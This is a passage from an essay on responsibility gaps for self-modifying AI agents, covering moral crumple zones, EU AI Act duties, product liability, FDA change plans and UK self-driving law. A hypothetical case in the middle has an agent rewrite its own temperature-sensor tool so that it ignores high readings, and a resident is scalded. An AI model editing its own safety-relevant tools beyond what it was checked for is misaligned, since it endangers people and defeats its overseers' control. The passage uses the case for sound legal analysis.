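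The division is useful because a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. An insurance fund can compensate an injured passenger even if nobody can explain the crash. A complete log can let investigators explain it, but doesn't oblige anyone to compensate the passenger. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical tool or liability rule will be enough. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology and the organisation around it to follow relevant human reasons and suit human abilities.

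Their last category seems different from the others because an engineer who ignores a system's risks is neglecting an existing duty, so there is somebody to hold responsible. Calling this a gap could make ordinary negligence look like a puzzle about technology.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new kinds of technological entity. This view has some merit, because people do more than look for someone to blame after an accident. They ask for an explanation, demand a repair, and change what they expect of those involved. A regulator can insist on a recall before anyone knows which engineer made the mistake. But these practices still need someone who can respond. Restoring an agent's old weights may stop it from causing more harm,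 but the agent can't compensate the victim or decide to test more carefully next time.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The second claim is plausible for a harmless accident, but much harder to accept when a company that profits from the agent could have prevented the harm cheaply.

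### Blaming the nearest person

Matthias worries that nobody will deserve the blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of a complex automated system can be blamed anyway, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. The title compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Other pipes could not supply water because somebody had left their valves shut after a test two days earlier. The operators thought the system had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a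 third of the core melted.

Two weeks later a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Nothing in the room showed that the valves were shut. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe and decided to keep the reactor running. The designers and managers had more control over these conditions than the operators did, but the operators were on duty when the accident happened.

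Elish sees the same pattern in the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the automated system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off could end up in a similar position, as could an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a month.

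Matthias asks who deserves blame and Elish asks who receives it, so both can be right. Together, their arguments are a reason to be careful with rules that simply require a human to be in charge. Such a rule provides someone to blame, but it improves safety only if that person has enough information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or keeping a water supply safe, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or lift. A general office assistant is usually not high-risk.

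The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows what counts as a safety component. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't qualify, so Matthias's lift program, which tries to shorten waiting times, would probably not be high-risk.

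The provider of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, test it before release, document it, build in logging and monitor it after sale. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the system becomes dangerous, the deployer has to stop using it and report the problem.

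Four articles matter most for agents that change.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to trust it too much, overriding it and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements help prevent moral crumple zones, but the Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum rate at which overseers must catch faults. A firm could appoint a well-trained overseer and still send her more alerts than she can read.

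Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a hiring system that learns from its own past choices may become steadily more biased. The rule is less suited to an agent that rewrites a program, because the new program may be faulty without any biased data. The provider then has to rely on the article's general requirements for accuracy and robustness.

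Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A provider can specify such changes for a network that adjusts a few settings within known limits, but it is much less clear how it could describe in advance every tool that an agent might write. If "the agent may make any edit that passes its own tests" were a sufficient description, the exception would cover almost any change the agent made.

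Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must give the new one information and technical help. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider what information and access they will give. The European Union has now added fines for breaking these duties to cooperate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies it is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €3 million.

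#### When the rules start

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for making sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
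| After 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for products put on the market from then on |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk products, and matching rules for machinery |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound must meet a transparency duty by 2 December 2026. Neither that duty nor the new bans require anyone to test whether an agent does its job safely.

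High-risk systems already on the market get further relief, because they have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments don't settle whether an agent that rewrites its own tools has significantly changed its design. If a company releases an agent in November 2027 and it has rewritten most of its tools by the following March, the company might argue that the design is unchanged because the ability to rewrite tools was always part of it. A regulator might answer that the tools are the design, so rewriting them changes it.

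### Robots and compensation

A robot's safety system could have fallen under both the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation until the Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

That regulation already has rules for "self-evolving behaviour". Its risk assessment must cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from how the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must assess it. These rules suit learned policies because they limit what a robot may do without requiring anyone to predict each movement. But unintended changes in behaviour are harder to assess than intended ones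 and may be more dangerous.

The new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people for harm from defective products, including software. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was defective. According to one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

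The directive makes the maker liable for a defective product whether or not it predicted the particular failure. This is close to a direct answer, at least on compensation, to Matthias's argument that a maker shouldn't be liable for an action it couldn't predict. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. Proving that is much harder than showing that the maker didn't expect the failure.

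The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Matthias's executive couldn't use it to claim compensation for a missed business deal. The directive takes effect through national laws, which may differ in detail.

### A case with three companies

Suppose that in 2028 firm A supplies a general-purpose language model. Firm B builds a harness around it and sells the result under its own name as an agent that keeps the water in a city's heating network at a safe temperature. The agent is high-risk because its purpose is to make a heating supply safe. Firm C, which runs the network, buys the agent and switches on B's self-editing option, which was off at the time of sale.

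A few weeks later, the agent rewrites the tool that reads the temperature sensors. The new version ignores sudden high readings, because most of those in the log came from faulty sensors. One day a high reading is real, the agent doesn't respond, and the water scalds a resident.

Before C changes the setting, the duties are fairly clear.

| Firm | What it has to check | What it may never check |
|---|---|---|
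| A, model supplier | The model, and what B needs to know about its abilities and limits | How the model behaves in a heating network |
| B, provider | The whole agent, its risks, its logs and its controls for human oversight | C's sensors and staff |
| C, deployer | The agent's daily operation, following B's instructions | The model's weights and B's test results |

If A's model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, A must also evaluate it and test it against attack. A still has no duty to test every product that others build on it. B assesses the agent itself, and the law doesn't require an outside body to repeat that assessment.

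What happens next depends largely on B's documentation. If B assessed the self-editing option and documented which changes it allowed, an edit within those limits isn't a substantial modification. B remains the provider, and investigators would ask whether it tested the option properly, for example by checking that an edited tool still responded to a real temperature rise. C would have to show that it followed the instructions and assigned someone competent to monitor the agent.

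If B's assessment assumed that self-editing would stay off, C has made a change that B didn't plan for. If that change affects the agent's compliance with the Act, C becomes the provider and has to meet all of the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment. B has to help by supplying information. An engineer at C could make C the provider by changing one setting, without realising the legal effect.

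The case is hardest if B included the option but left it out of the assessment. Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment, so B's omission could make C the provider. That seems unfair to C, because B should have expected customers to use an option it had built. B would not necessarily escape responsibility, since providers must also consider foreseeable misuse when they assess risks. An authority might therefore find both that B's original assessment was inadequate and that C should have carried out a new one.

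#### What the rules leave open

Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a system becomes a new provider. In this case C changed a setting, but the agent wrote the faulty tool. The edit could reasonably be attributed to C, which allowed it, unless B delivered the agent with self-editing already on. C would then only have used the product, and B would probably remain the provider, but the Act has no specific rule for changes that a system makes to itself.

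There is also no rule for adding up small changes. Fifty edits might each have a negligible effect on safety but together make the agent unsafe. If C checks only whether each new edit is substantial, it may never find a reason to reassess the agent. C could compare each new version with the one B originally assessed, but it would need a saved copy of that version, and repeating thousands of test runs after every edit may be too expensive.

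Timing is also a difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether an edit is substantial before the agent uses it, and the agent may use a new tool within seconds. The simplest solution would be to hold every edit that affects the sensors until a person approves it or it passes an independent test. The Act's general duties might require this in a heating network, but no article does so explicitly.

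The resident has an easier task than the investigators. She can claim against B as the manufacturer of the agent, and also against A if a defect in the model contributed. If the defect came from software that B still controlled, B can't avoid liability just because the faulty tool appeared after the sale. If C modified the agent outside B's control, C may count as a manufacturer too, although it is unclear whether this applies to a company that modifies a product only for its own use. She may also be able to sue C for negligence under national law. If several firms are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

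She may therefore receive compensation without learning who made the worst mistake. Investigators could find out by running the old and new versions of the tool on the same sensor readings, then checking who could have seen the difference before the accident. They would need the logs of both edits and temperatures. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident. An agent that edits itself ten times a day could make 150 more changes in that time, so C should save the version involved immediately.

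### American medical devices and British cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

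This is more specific than the exception in the AI Act, because the manufacturer has to supply a test method for each kind of change. It would suit a scanner program that its maker retrains twice a year on images from new hospitals, but it would be much less suitable for an agent that can write any new tool. The FDA's guidance on writing the plans is not binding, but the plans themselves have had a basis in US law since 2022.

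The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with Elish's concern. For each car the government authorises as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most offences that result from the driving. They must still take over if the car requests it with enough warning, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

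This rule moves the blame away from the nearest human for most of the journey, but the handover is still a weak point. Someone who has been reading for an hour may not understand what is happening on the road in time to take over, so whether the rule is fair depends on how long the warning is and whether anyone has tested it on distracted people. The rule also doesn't protect drivers using assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), who remain responsible throughout.

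### Promises without legal force

The companies that build the most advanced agents also made voluntary promises in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and examine its systems. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

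Evaluators working under these promises could still find things that the laws would miss. An embedded evaluator might see an agent's edits before release, while a regulator usually becomes involved after a product is on sale or has caused harm. The evaluator's position is weaker in another way, because if the company can withdraw access at any time, it can do so when the findings become inconvenient. A contract could reduce this problem by fixing the length of the appointment, the records the evaluator may see and the right to publish. To let the evaluator stop a release as well, the company would have to give up some of its power over that decision.
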